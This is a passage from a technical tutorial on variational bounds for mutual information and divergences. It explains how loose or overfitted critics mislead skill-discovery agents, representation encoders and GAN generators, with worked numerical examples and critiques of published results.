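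The average in the bound must run over the states that the current policy visits. Suppose the skills used to go to separate rooms, and the critic assigns probability 0.9 to the matching skill in each room. On those old episodes the average reward is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. Now suppose the policy changes so that both skills go left. On current episodes, the reward is 0.588 for skill 1 and −1.609 for skill 2, an average of −0.511, while the true information is 0. The current average is a valid floor, but the old average of 0.588 is far above the truth. Many reinforcement-learning systems store old episodes in a replay buffer and reuse them. Training the critic on these episodes can only loosen the bound, but averaging the reward over them can invalidate it. (Even with current states, a finite sample can inflate the average.)

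A lower bound can also be far too low even when repeated runs agree closely, so agreement is weak evidence that the bound is tight. In *GILBO*, Alemi and Fischer (2018) measured how much information a generated image carries about the random input that produced it. They froze each generator and trained a new critic to infer the input from the image. For three GANs that produced faces, the bounds were 41, 70 and 104 nats. Over 128 repetitions per model, the error stayed below 2% of the mean. They then replaced the single critic with a separate, computationally intensive optimization for each image, and the bounds rose to 87, 111 and 155 nats. The first bounds were therefore at least 46, 41 and 51 nats too low, though they ranked the three models in the same order.

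Some looseness comes from the reward formula, and no amount of critic training removes it. Gregor and colleagues proposed a second algorithm in which the agent's entire trajectory, Ω, plays the part of the skill. Its reward compares how probable each action is with and without knowledge of the final state. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that the information also contains a term for the environment's transitions,

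$$\log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\,|\,\tau_t,a_t,s_f)}{p(s_{t+1}\,|\,\tau_t,a_t)},$$

where τ_t is the history up to time t and s_f is the final state. In a deterministic environment this term is zero. In a random one the reward omits it, and Kwon found that training then converges to worse solutions.

If an agent has only one button, which sends it to either of two rooms at random, the trajectory records the room, so the information between trajectory and final state is log 2. The action is always the same, however, so the reward is 0. The omitted term is, on average, a conditional mutual information, which cannot be negative, so the original reward remains a lower bound. Kwon's remedy is to model the transitions and add the missing term. As Kwon points out, the corrected quantity is no longer a lower bound, because errors in the transition model can make it too high or too low. It's also debatable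 whether the agent should get credit for the random choice of room, which the corrected objective counts as an outcome of the agent's options even though the agent has no influence over it.

### New states earn too little

A loose bound causes trouble for a policy because it is looser in some states than in others. The critic is accurate in states the agent has visited often and poor in states it has never seen. Suppose there are 128 skills, and only one of them reaches a certain room. Under the true probabilities, the room identifies the skill with certainty, so the reward there would be log 128, or 4.85 nats. A critic without data from the room may predict all skills with equal probability, which gives a reward of 0, or confidently predict the wrong skill, which gives a negative reward. If the agent was receiving 3 nats in familiar states, entering the room lowers its reward even though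 the true information increases.

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls this pessimistic exploration. A critic can be uncertain about the skill because several skills visit the same state, which the policy should fix, or because the critic lacks data, which more visits would fix. The reward log q(z|s) − log p(z) is low in both cases. *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, a comparative study from 2022, makes the same criticism of variational intrinsic control.

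The remedy from Strouse and colleagues, DISDAIN, trains several critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the critics should agree. Where data are scarce, they may not. With N critics q₁, …, q_N, the policy earns a bonus for visiting states where they disagree:

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=H\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(z|s)\right)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\big(q_i(z|s)\big).$$

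The bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. With two critics, it equals the JS divergence between their predictions. If one assigns probability 1 to skill 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to skill 2, the bonus is log 2. If both assign probability 1/2 to each skill, the bonus is 0, because both predict that the state doesn't identify the skill.

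Strouse and colleagues first tested DISDAIN on a grid of four rooms with 104 squares. The agent starts in a corner and takes 20 steps, enough to reach all but one square, so it can learn at most 103 distinguishable skills. They report the exponential of the average reward as the effective number of skills. Without a bonus, agents never exceeded 30 and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN they learned roughly three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. In nats, the average reward rose from about 3.4 to 4.5, out of a maximum of 4.63. These results come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, so they are better evidence of what the methods can do than of how reliably they do it. A simple bonus for rarely visited squares worked about as well. Using several critics without the bonus helped only a little.

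Counting visits is impractical when the input is a screen of pixels, so the second test used 57 Atari games, with 64 skills, 40 critics and three runs per game. For comparison, the test also included the bonus from random network distillation, a popular exploration method that wasn't designed for skill discovery.

| Change from skill discovery without a bonus | Games improved, of 57 | Gain above 5 skills | Gain above 10 skills |
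|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several critics, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 28 | 2 | 1 |

DISDAIN's improvement is widespread but usually modest, at five added skills or fewer in 39 of the 57 games. Random network distillation helped in about half the games, as expected by chance, and did harm once its bonus was about as large as the skill reward. This supports the diagnosis, because random network distillation should have helped too if agents only needed a general push toward novelty.

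In their implementation, Strouse and colleagues replaced negative skill rewards with zero. An earlier version of their paper said that this tightened the bound, a claim they later corrected. Clipping the average reward would tighten the bound, but they clipped each sample's reward. In the case above where both skills go left, the rewards of 0.588 and −1.609 become 0.588 and 0, which average 0.294, although the true information is zero. Clipping may help training, but a skill count computed from clipped rewards is no longer a guaranteed minimum.

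*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, published in 2023, identifies a limit of the bonus. Disagreement among the critics disappears as data accumulates, so the first skills to reach a new region remove the bonus there. Skills still crowded together in the old region then get little bonus for following.

### Different, but not usefully different

Suppose now that the critic is perfect and the bound is tight. A robot arm with 16 skills could hold one joint at 16 slightly different angles. If the sensors can tell the angles apart, the critic identifies every skill, and the information is log 16, or 2.77 nats. Sixteen skills that run in 16 directions across a field also give 2.77 nats. The objective doesn't favor the second set, and the first is easier to learn.

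KL can grow without limit, while JS cannot exceed log 2, but KL still does not measure how far apart two behaviors are physically. Two bell curves with centers 1 mm apart and standard deviations of 0.1 mm have a KL divergence of 50 nats. The divergence is still 50 nats if the centers are 1 m apart and the standard deviations are 0.1 m.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew about this problem, writing that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. They address it with a bonus for random actions, since a skill that acts randomly needs some distance from the others to remain identifiable. They state that in a grid world the unique optimum is for the skills to divide the squares evenly, but their proof shows only that, with two skills, an even division is one optimum without the bonus and close to optimal with it. Without the bonus, two skills that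 each push against the walls of their own corner also reach the optimum, log 2. The bonus favors the even division because only two of the four moves keep an agent in a corner, but at a weight of 0.1 on a large grid, the advantage is only about 0.07 nats.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that DIAYN's use of single states creates another loophole. Skills can earn rewards for being easy to tell apart midway, even if they all end in the same place. The suggested countermeasures supplement the mutual information with an external reward, a curiosity bonus or a more structured skill vector.

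Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, instead replaced the KL divergence in the objective. Their critic f(s,z) still scores matched pairs of states and skills against mismatched ones, but its output may not change faster than the distance between its inputs. The highest score under this restriction is a Wasserstein distance:

$$I_W(S;Z)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[f]\big).$$

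The restriction is written as ‖f‖_L ≤ 1. Under it, two nearly identical joint angles can earn only a small score, even if a sensor can reliably tell them apart. Park and colleagues measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. Pixel differences would be a poor measure, because two pictures can differ in many pixels and still show almost the same situation.

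After some simplification, the reward for moving from s to s′ is

$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z,$$

where φ is a network that maps each state to a point in a small space, and z is a direction in that space. States one step apart must map to points at most one unit apart. The agent thus earns reward for covering ground in direction z. Wobbling back and forth earns nothing overall, because the gains and losses cancel.

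This is still a joint maximization, and any critic that obeys the restriction gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. The training objective is only approximately such a bound, because it restricts φ separately instead of the whole critic and enforces the restriction through a penalty that tolerates small violations.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robot environments, three of which supplied only camera images. METRA covered the most ground in most environments. Only METRA learned to make a four-legged or humanoid robot move around from images. DIAYN and DADS, another mutual-information method, explored little of the space, though Park and colleagues did not run DADS on images because it required too much computation. When a second controller combined the frozen skills to solve five tasks, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best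 results.

These experiments measured coverage, not mutual information. DIAYN's low coverage could mean that it reached high true mutual information through trivial differences between skills, or that its loose bound kept it from exploring, as in the four rooms. CIC, which combines mutual information with an exploration bonus, also covered little ground, which favors the first explanation. But one hybrid method is weak evidence, and both problems may have been present. METRA also optimizes something close to coverage, so the tests on tasks are a fairer comparison.

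Whether more information makes skills more useful seems to depend on the environment. It did in the four rooms, where Strouse and colleagues took each reachable square as a goal and ran the skill to which the critic assigned the highest probability for that square. Agents with more skills reached more goals. Any difference the critic can detect on that grid is a difference in square, so none is trivial, whereas a robot with continuous joint angles can produce endless trivial differences.

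The designer can also choose which differences count by limiting the critic's input. Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN's critic only the position of the ant robot's center of mass, and the resulting skills did better on a navigation task. The restricted score is still a lower bound on the information the full state carries about the skill, since a function of the state cannot carry more of that information than the state does. In the two-bit example, a similar limit on the critic kept it from detecting the generator's stuck bit. Here the limit helps, because the policy isn't rewarded for differences outside the critic's input.

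### Tighter bounds can give worse features

Researchers have also maximized these bounds to train encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for later use. Like the policy, an encoder controls the distributions that the critic compares. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether mutual information explains the quality of the features.

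In one experiment, researchers cut pictures of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and gave each half an encoder. They trained the encoders to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sets of features. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recognize the digit from the features of the top half. The same kind of classifier gets about 85% right from the raw pixels, and ordinary networks trained with labels get about 94%.

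In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible by construction, so no setting of their weights could change the true information. The bound and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training. Since the divergence was constant, the bound rose only because the gap between it and the divergence shrank. The encoders had rearranged the features into a form that both the critic and the linear classifier could use. Tschannen and colleagues then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the linear classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy dropped below its accuracy on raw pixels, even though the true information was unchanged.

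Another experiment used encoders that could discard information. They started close to the identity function, which keeps everything, and both halves of each picture had the same added noise. As the bound rose, the encoders became harder to invert. They may still have preserved all the information mathematically, but recovering the input from the features would have required more and more numerical precision. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that the bounds favor encoders that suppress much of the noise, even though both halves share it and it is therefore part of the information the encoders were supposed to keep.

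They also varied the critic. A small neural network that received both sets of features together gave a tighter value of Nguyen and colleagues' bound than a bilinear critic, which only multiplies the two sets of features through a matrix of weights. But encoders trained with the bilinear critic did clearly better than those trained with the neural critic, which barely beat raw pixels. The tighter bound is preferable for measuring information, but when the bound is used to train an encoder, the critic also determines which features are rewarded, and a simple critic rewards features that a simple classifier can use.

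Finally, they trained different encoders to reach the same value of the bound, 2 nats in one set of runs and 4 in another. Convolutional encoders, which are designed for images, gave clearly better features than plain networks, although the two kinds did equally well when trained with labels. All of these experiments used halves of digit images and a linear classifier, and a stronger classifier could undo some of the damage that a linear one cannot. But even these small experiments show, through the invertible encoders, that encoders with exactly the same mutual information can give features that are better or worse than raw pixels.

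## When a finite-sample estimate exceeds the true divergence

The guarantee that a maximizer's score stays at or below the true divergence assumes exact averages. When the averages are estimated from samples, the score can exceed the true divergence, and the maximizer can be rewarded for divergence that doesn't exist.

Write L_n(T) for the f-divergence bound computed from n samples of each distribution. For a critic T chosen before the draw, L_n(T) equals L(T) on average. But training searches for the critic with the highest L_n, and a critic can come out on top partly because it happens to fit the sample. Hence

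$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_T L_n(T)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_T L(T).$$

On average, the fitted critic's score is at least as high as the best exact score in the critic class, which can fall short of the divergence. Either the excess or the shortfall can be larger, so the average score can be above or below the divergence.

### Critics that memorize their samples

Suppose P and Q are the same distribution, uniform over a million pictures, and we draw 100 pictures from each. In 99% of such draws, the two samples share no pictures. A critic can then output 0.99 on the first sample, 0.01 on the second and 1/2 on every other picture. Estimated from these samples, its bound on JS is 0.683 nats, close to the maximum of log 2, although the true JS is 0. Its exact bound under P and Q is about −0.0003, because almost all pictures are in neither sample. Evaluating the same critic on a second draw from each distribution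 would reveal the overestimate.

Larger samples don't help if the critic can memorize them too. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) compares a Gaussian with a sample of m points from it, treating the sample as a distribution that gives each point probability 1/m. The JS divergence between the two is log 2 for any m, because the sample puts all its probability on points that together have probability zero under the Gaussian. Two samples from the same Gaussian also have a JS divergence of log 2. In high dimensions, the JS divergence stays above log 2 − 1/m with high probability even if every point is blurred with a little noise.

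Limiting the critic helps. For a critic with p parameters, Arora and colleagues proved that the best score on the samples is, with high probability, within ε of the best exact score once the sample size reaches about p/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. A network of fixed size can represent only so many substantially different critics, and a large enough sample gives accurate averages for all of them at once. The proof needs bounded scores, so the GAN's logarithm has to be cut off near zero. Maximizing the bound with such a critic preserves its guarantee up to ε, but minimizing it may still produce a generator that has few distinct outputs and that the critic cannot distinguish from the data.

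A bigger critic may not give a better estimate. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) varied the critic's depth at a true mutual information of 2 bits and found no clear gain in accuracy on Gaussian data, images or sentence embeddings.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and MINE

Many estimators of mutual information use a bound on KL named after the probabilists Donsker and Varadhan:

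$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}].$$

Multiplying the density q by exp(T) and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives a distribution G with density g = q·exp(T)/E_Q[exp(T)]. The right side of the bound is the average of log(g/q) under P, so the gap between the two sides is KL(P‖G). The bound holds because this gap is never negative. The gap is zero when T equals log(p/q) plus any constant.

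For the same critic, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is at least as high as Nguyen and colleagues' bound for KL, E_P[T] − E_Q[exp(T−1)], because log z never exceeds z/e. In the letter example, both bounds equal 0.100 nats for the critic with outputs of 1.2 and 0.8. If we add 1 to both outputs, the Donsker–Varadhan bound stays at 0.100, but the other falls to −0.653.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built an estimator called MINE on this bound. P is the joint distribution of two variables and Q is the product of their marginals, which one can sample by shuffling the pairs. MINE is the highest score any critic in the class reaches on n samples, so the critic is fitted and scored on the same data. Its gradient contains a ratio of two averages, and small-batch estimates of that ratio are biased. Belghazi and colleagues reduced this bias by using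 a moving average over past batches in the denominator.

"Mutual Information Neural Estimation" uses its estimator, MINE, both to raise and to lower mutual information. In one application, it trains a GAN's generator to raise the information between its code and its images, so that the images will be more varied. In another, it trains an encoder to lower the information between an image and its features.

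### Rare samples that never appear

The second term of the Donsker–Varadhan bound is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A few rare points with high scores can dominate this average, and a finite sample may contain none of them. The estimated term is then too small, and because the bound subtracts it, the estimate of the bound is too high.

Suppose Q produces a red ball with probability 1/1000 and a white ball otherwise, while P produces each colour half the time. KL(P‖Q) is then 2.76 nats. If the critic uses the true density ratio and the average under P is exact, the only error comes from estimating the average under Q with 100 draws.

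| Red balls among 100 draws from Q | Probability | Donsker–Varadhan estimate | Nguyen and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 3.45 | 3.26 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.06 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.41 | −6.73 |
| Average over all draws | | 3.22 | 2.76 |

Both estimates are too high in nine draws out of ten. Nguyen and colleagues' estimate is still correct on average, because occasional very low values offset the usual overestimate. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is too high even on average, because it subtracts the log of a sample average, and that log is on average below the log of the true average. Poole and colleagues conclude that a Donsker–Varadhan score computed from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

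Fitting the critic to such a sample makes the overestimate much larger. If the 100 draws contain no red ball, the critic can raise its score for red without any penalty. A critic that outputs 20 for red and 0 for white gives an estimate of 10 nats, and one that outputs 200 for red gives 100 nats. The exact bound for the first critic is −3.09 nats.

*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) argues that MINE is unlikely to overestimate, since it converges to the best exact score in the critic class, which cannot exceed the true information. This is correct in the limit of large samples, but the 100 draws in the example are far from that limit. It would take a few thousand draws for red balls to turn up reliably.

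### What N samples can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no other formula can avoid this problem without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose a procedure takes N samples from Q and outputs a number that, for every P and Q, is at most KL(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then that number is at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the procedure is given P exactly.

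The proof extends the idea of the unseen red ball to any P and Q. Replace Q with a mixture Q′ that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The density of Q′ is at least p/N everywhere, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most log N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2, all N draws from Q′ come from Q, and the sample then has the same distribution as N draws from Q itself. If the procedure often output more than log N on samples from Q, it would therefore do so at least a quarter as often on samples from Q′, where that output exceeds the true divergence.

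Their result for mutual information has slightly different constants. If the procedure is correct with probability 0.99 for every joint distribution, and the number of pairs N is at least 50, its output is at most 2 log N + 5 with probability at least 0.96. With a million pairs, it can therefore certify at most 32.6 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for a procedure with n samples from each distribution, and the limit is again log n.

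This contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with M, the largest score the critic T can give. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the sampling error of an average by the range of the averaged quantity. The proof averaged exp(T) but used the range of T, and the range of exp(T) grows exponentially with M. MINE's consistency theorem, which concerns the limit of infinite data, doesn't depend on that step.

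The limit applies only to guarantees that must hold for every distribution, so it is compatible with *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021), which proves error bounds for Donsker–Varadhan estimates under conditions on the distributions. The limit also doesn't apply to the Barber–Agakov bound when the experimenter knows the distribution of Z, as in skill discovery with uniform skills. In that case, only the average of log q(z|s) has to be estimated, with no exponential term, and held-out data can measure this average if q never gets too close to zero.

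The theorem also permits accurate estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracting the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because each term has its own error. They tested this on 128-dimensional Gaussians with a true mutual information of 106.29 nats, where a model of the correct form gave 104.18. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate was 61.96, and they report that such estimates were highly unstable. The 61.96 figure isn't a guaranteed lower bound either, since they tuned every method's settings using the true answer.

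### Variance and consistency tests

In the example with the balls, the error came from rare draws with a large density ratio. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed how quickly it grows. Write r for the density ratio p/q. Its variance under Q is E_P[r] − 1. Since the average of r is at least the exponential of the average of log r, this is at least exp(KL) − 1. The average of r over n draws therefore has variance

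$$\mathrm{Var}\;\ge\;\frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}-1}{n}.$$

For the balls, this minimum is 0.15 with 100 draws, while the actual variance is 2.49. The number of draws must grow exponentially with the divergence to keep the minimum constant. This result applies to the best critic. A worse critic can have lower variance, but its bound is looser.

Song and Ermon also measured bias and variance on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, in batches of 64. The table includes the contrastive bound, whose estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

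| True mutual information (nats) | Nguyen and colleagues: bias | Variance | Contrastive: bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2.30 | 16.50 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 99.0 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

The trend is more trustworthy than the reported variance of 99.0, which is inconsistent with the mean squared error of 28.43 that the paper gives for the same case. A mean squared error cannot be smaller than the variance.

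Their remedy, SMILE, limits exp(T) in the logarithmic term to values between exp(−τ) and exp(τ). With τ = 1 and a true value of 10 nats, the variance fell to 0.34 and the bias was only 0.03. But SMILE isn't a lower bound. With the balls and the true density ratio, it gives 3.45 nats even if every average is exact, because clipping removes nearly all of the red ball's contribution, as if every sample lacked a red ball. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) also found that SMILE overestimated when the true information was high. SMILE may still be a good choice when low noise matters most, but it is a less trustworthy reward for a maximizer because it can exceed the true divergence even with exact averages.

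For images, where the true mutual information is unknown, Song and Ermon checked whether estimates satisfy three properties of mutual information. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when a processed copy of the data is added, and should double for two independent copies of a problem. In the basic version, one variable was a picture and the other its top rows. No method passed every test. For the critic-based methods, the ratio of the two-copy estimate to the one-copy estimate fell towards 1, instead of staying at 2, when many rows were visible.

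In a variant with randomly rotated digits, MINE's estimate rose by 30% when a processed copy was added, even though the copy contains no new information. With random shifts, it rose by 28%. A maximizer rewarded with this estimate could increase its reward by repeating information it had already provided. The contrastive bound's ratio was exactly 1.00 on this test, which is correct, but it was also 1.00 on the doubling test, where the correct ratio is 2. The bound had probably reached its cap on both tests.

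### A bound with a cap

The contrastive bound, also called CPC or InfoNCE, compares each pair with mismatched pairs from the same batch. For K pairs and a positive critic f, it is

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K f(x_i,y_j)}\right].$$

The numerator is also one of the K positive terms in the sum in the denominator, so the ratio never exceeds K and the score never exceeds log K, for any critic. With 64 pairs the cap is 4.16 nats, which is why the estimate in the last row of the table was about 4.1 in every batch when the true value was 10.

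The cap limits overestimation but does not prevent it. Suppose X and Y are independent and the critic has memorized the pairs in a fixed data set. The estimate on that data approaches log K, although the true mutual information is 0. The cap also removes a maximizer's reward for any further information once the estimate is near log K. Raising the cap by 1 nat requires a batch about 2.7 times as large, and the number of critic evaluations grows with the square of the batch size.

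Poole and colleagues constructed a family of bounds that interpolates between the contrastive bound and Nguyen and colleagues' bound. The cap is log(K/α), where K is the number of pairs and α is a parameter. With 64 pairs and α = 0.01, the cap is 8.76 nats. Lowering α reduces the bias at high information and increases the variance.

### What each direction needs from its samples

Suppose a policy is rewarded for moving away from Q, which is uniform over 100 rooms, and the critic is trained on 100 visits sampled from Q. A sample of that size misses about 37 rooms. If the policy spreads its visits evenly over those 37 rooms, its true KL from Q is log(100/37), or 0.99 nats. But a critic that outputs 20 in those rooms and 0 elsewhere gives a Donsker–Varadhan estimate of 20 nats. Retraining the critic on the same 100 visits doesn't correct this, because they still don't include those rooms. With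 a large new sample from Q, the estimate drops to 0.99 nats, which matches the true divergence.

The maximizer's guarantee therefore requires samples that were not used to train the critic, and scores whose averages can be estimated accurately from those samples. Accurate estimation is easy for the JS bound. If the critic's outputs stay between 0.01 and 0.99, its log loss on any sample varies by at most log 99, or 4.60 nats. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-out samples then give a margin of 0.07 nats at 99% confidence, so a held-out score of 0.30 implies a JS of at least 0.23 at that confidence. Using the same held-out set to choose the best of 1,000 critics raises the margin to 0.11. For the KL bound, the margin depends on the range of exp(T), and the required sample soon becomes impractically large as the KL grows.

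An agent can often get fresh samples of its own behavior easily, by scoring each new episode before the critic trains on it. It can't get fresh samples from Q if Q is a fixed collection of recordings. Researchers often test estimators by drawing a new batch at every training step, but Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that this hides overfitting. For fixed data, the team stops training early and repeats the estimate on subsets to see whether it changes with sample size. They report reliable estimates for 500-dimensional variables from as few as 256 samples, provided the dependence between the variables has only a few underlying dimensions.

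For a minimizer, an overfitted critic can keep the score high even when the generator already matches the data, so training pushes a good generator away from the solution. A generator can also bring the training score near zero by copying the training images. Its JS divergence from the true distribution may still be log 2 in that case, by Arora and colleagues' result on the Gaussian.

*Neural Entropic Estimation* (2019) notes that a validation set can reveal overfitting, but that underfitting is hard to detect without knowing the true value. More held-out data from the same two distributions won't help the minimizer if the critic cannot detect the difference between them.

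## What happens when a generator minimizes the bound

A generator and its critic move the same score in opposite directions, so the outcome can depend on which of them comes first. In general,

$$\min_\theta\max_T L(\theta,T)\;\ge\;\max_T\min_\theta L(\theta,T).$$

The left side fixes the generator first and then maximizes over critics. If the critic class is rich enough, this inner maximum is the true divergence, so the left side is the lowest divergence any generator can reach. The right side fixes the critic first and then minimizes that critic's score over generators.

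Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the generator can emit only one letter, always A or always B. If it emits A, the best GAN critic outputs 1/3 for A and 1 for B, and its bound equals the true JS of 0.216 nats. Emitting B gives the same value. If the critic is fixed first, the generator emits whichever letter has the higher critic output. The best critic then outputs 1/2 for both letters, which gives a bound of 0, although the true JS is still 0.216.

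If the generator can mix the letters in any proportion, this difference disappears, because both orders give 0. But only the generator-first order identifies the right generator, because every generator scores 0 against a critic that outputs 1/2 everywhere.

GAN training is meant to solve the generator-first problem. In practice it alternates between updating the critic and the generator, so each network is updated against a version of the other that is about to change.

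### A small step against a fully trained critic

Suppose the critic is the best possible one for the current generator, and we then change the generator slightly. Shannon shows that the bound and the divergence have the same gradient at this point:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}D(\theta)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}L(\theta,T)\Big|_{T=T^*}.$$

We hold the critic T\* fixed while differentiating the right side. The gap between the divergence and the bound is then zero at the current θ and can't be negative at any other, so the current θ minimizes the gap. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so the divergence and the bound have equal slopes there.

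In the letter example from earlier, the data contain A with probability 0.8, and the generator starts by producing A with probability 0.5. We train the best critic for KL at that point, then change the generator's probability without retraining the critic.

| Generator's probability of A | Bound with the old critic | True KL(P‖Q) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1927 | 0.1927 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.1807 | 0.1809 | 0.0002 |
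| 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| 0.80 | −0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.90 | −0.287 | 0.044 | 0.332 |
| 1.00 | −0.407 | infinite | infinite |

A step of 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.0120 and the KL by 0.0118, so nearly all of the apparent progress is real. For small steps, the difference between these two decreases grows with the square of the step size, so a step ten times as long makes it about a hundred times as large.

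Shannon concludes that many critic updates followed by one generator update is a sensible strategy. If the critic is flexible enough and trains well, this amounts to slow gradient descent on the true divergence. Practitioners usually make only a few critic updates per generator update, or update both at once. Shannon notes that these faster schemes at least have the correct resting points, again assuming a rich critic. (A critic that can't represent T\* leaves a gap however long it trains, which is a separate problem.)

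Minimizing the lower bound is sound as long as the steps are small and the critic is close to optimal. The guarantee for maximizing the bound requires neither condition.

### A large step against a fixed critic

The rest of the table shows that the bound keeps falling as the generator moves past the point where it matches the data, until it emits only A, the best response that Hjelm and colleagues derived.

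In the original GAN loss, the generator affects the score only through the average of log(1−D), which has no lower limit. If the critic's output D is 0.99 at some point, a generator that produces only that point brings the average down to −4.6, or to −9.2 if D is 0.9999 there.

The shape of this loss also explains a result from Hjelm and colleagues, who adjusted the pixels of images against a fixed critic. Let d be the critic's log-odds, log(D/(1−D)). The slope of log(1−D) with respect to d is −D, so it is small in magnitude when the critic rates an image as fake and grows as the rating improves. Consistent with this, the gradient of the lower bound rose slowly throughout the descent. The slope of their boundary-seeking loss, d², shrinks to zero as d approaches 0, where the critic rates real and fake as equally likely. Its gradient started out large and soon vanished, so the images stopped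 changing.

In the table, the bound is already negative at the perfect generator, although no divergence can be negative. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, reports that in actual training the critic's objective was positive or large after the critic trained, and negative or very small after the generator trained. She describes training as cycling between an approximate divergence and something that isn't a divergence.

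She also offers a way to reconcile this with the idea of minimizing a divergence. One can see each generator step as overshooting, and the critic's training afterwards as a new estimate of the divergence. This resembles projected gradient descent, where a step may leave the permitted region and the next move returns to the nearest permitted point. Here the permitted region is the set of generator-critic pairs in which the critic is optimal. She notes that the comparison is imperfect because no real critic fully returns to optimality. It also applies only to methods that train the critic for many steps between generator updates, and the leading generator of human faces at the time used just one.

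### Cycling and mode collapse

Retraining the critic corrects the old score, but the generator may overshoot again when it trains against the new critic. Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the generator emits A with probability 0.6. Both networks take exact steps, as in the two-room game, except that the critic's outputs can't exceed 0.99.

| | Generator's probability of A | Critic's outputs for A and B | Bound | True JS |
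|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a critic step | 0.6 | 0.455, 0.556 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| After a generator step | 0 | 0.455, 0.556 | −0.056 | 0.216 |
| After a critic step | 0 | 0.99, 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
| After a generator step | 1 | 0.99, 0.333 | −1.887 | 0.216 |
| After a critic step | 1 | 0.333, 0.99 | 0.213 | 0.216 |

From this point, the generator switches letters at every step. The bound alternates between 0.213 and −1.887, while the true JS stays at 0.216, far above the 0.005 at which training began. Each network undoes the other's progress, and the generator gets worse even with perfect optimization. In the two-room game, exact steps could never lower the policy's score, because both networks were raising it.

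At any moment this generator produces only one of the two letters. This is called mode collapse, where a generator covers only a few of the varieties in the data, such as a handful of faces or a single digit. In the example, collapse and cycling have the same cause, because the generator's best response to a fixed critic is always to produce only the letter for which the critic's output is highest.

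Small generator steps avoid the cycle. At a probability of 0.6, the gradient points toward fewer As. If the generator changes the probability by 0.01 at a time and the critic is fully retrained after each change, the probability approaches 0.5. Hjelm and colleagues tested the opposite approach, with five generator updates per critic update, and with either of the two standard losses the pictures were still quite poor after the critic's 50th pass through the data.

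Another approach is to include the critic's next moves in the generator's objective. This is the idea of unrolled GANs, which Metz and colleagues proposed. Let T_k(θ) be the critic that results from k simulated training steps against the generator θ. The generator then minimizes L(θ, T_k(θ)) instead of L(θ,T), and its gradient has an extra term:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta,T_k(\theta))=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_k}\,\frac{dT_k}{d\theta}.$$

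The extra term accounts for how the critic would change in response to the generator. Setting k = 0 gives ordinary GAN training. If the simulated training succeeds, the objective approaches the inner maximum of the generator-first problem as k grows. That maximum equals the true divergence when the critic is rich enough.

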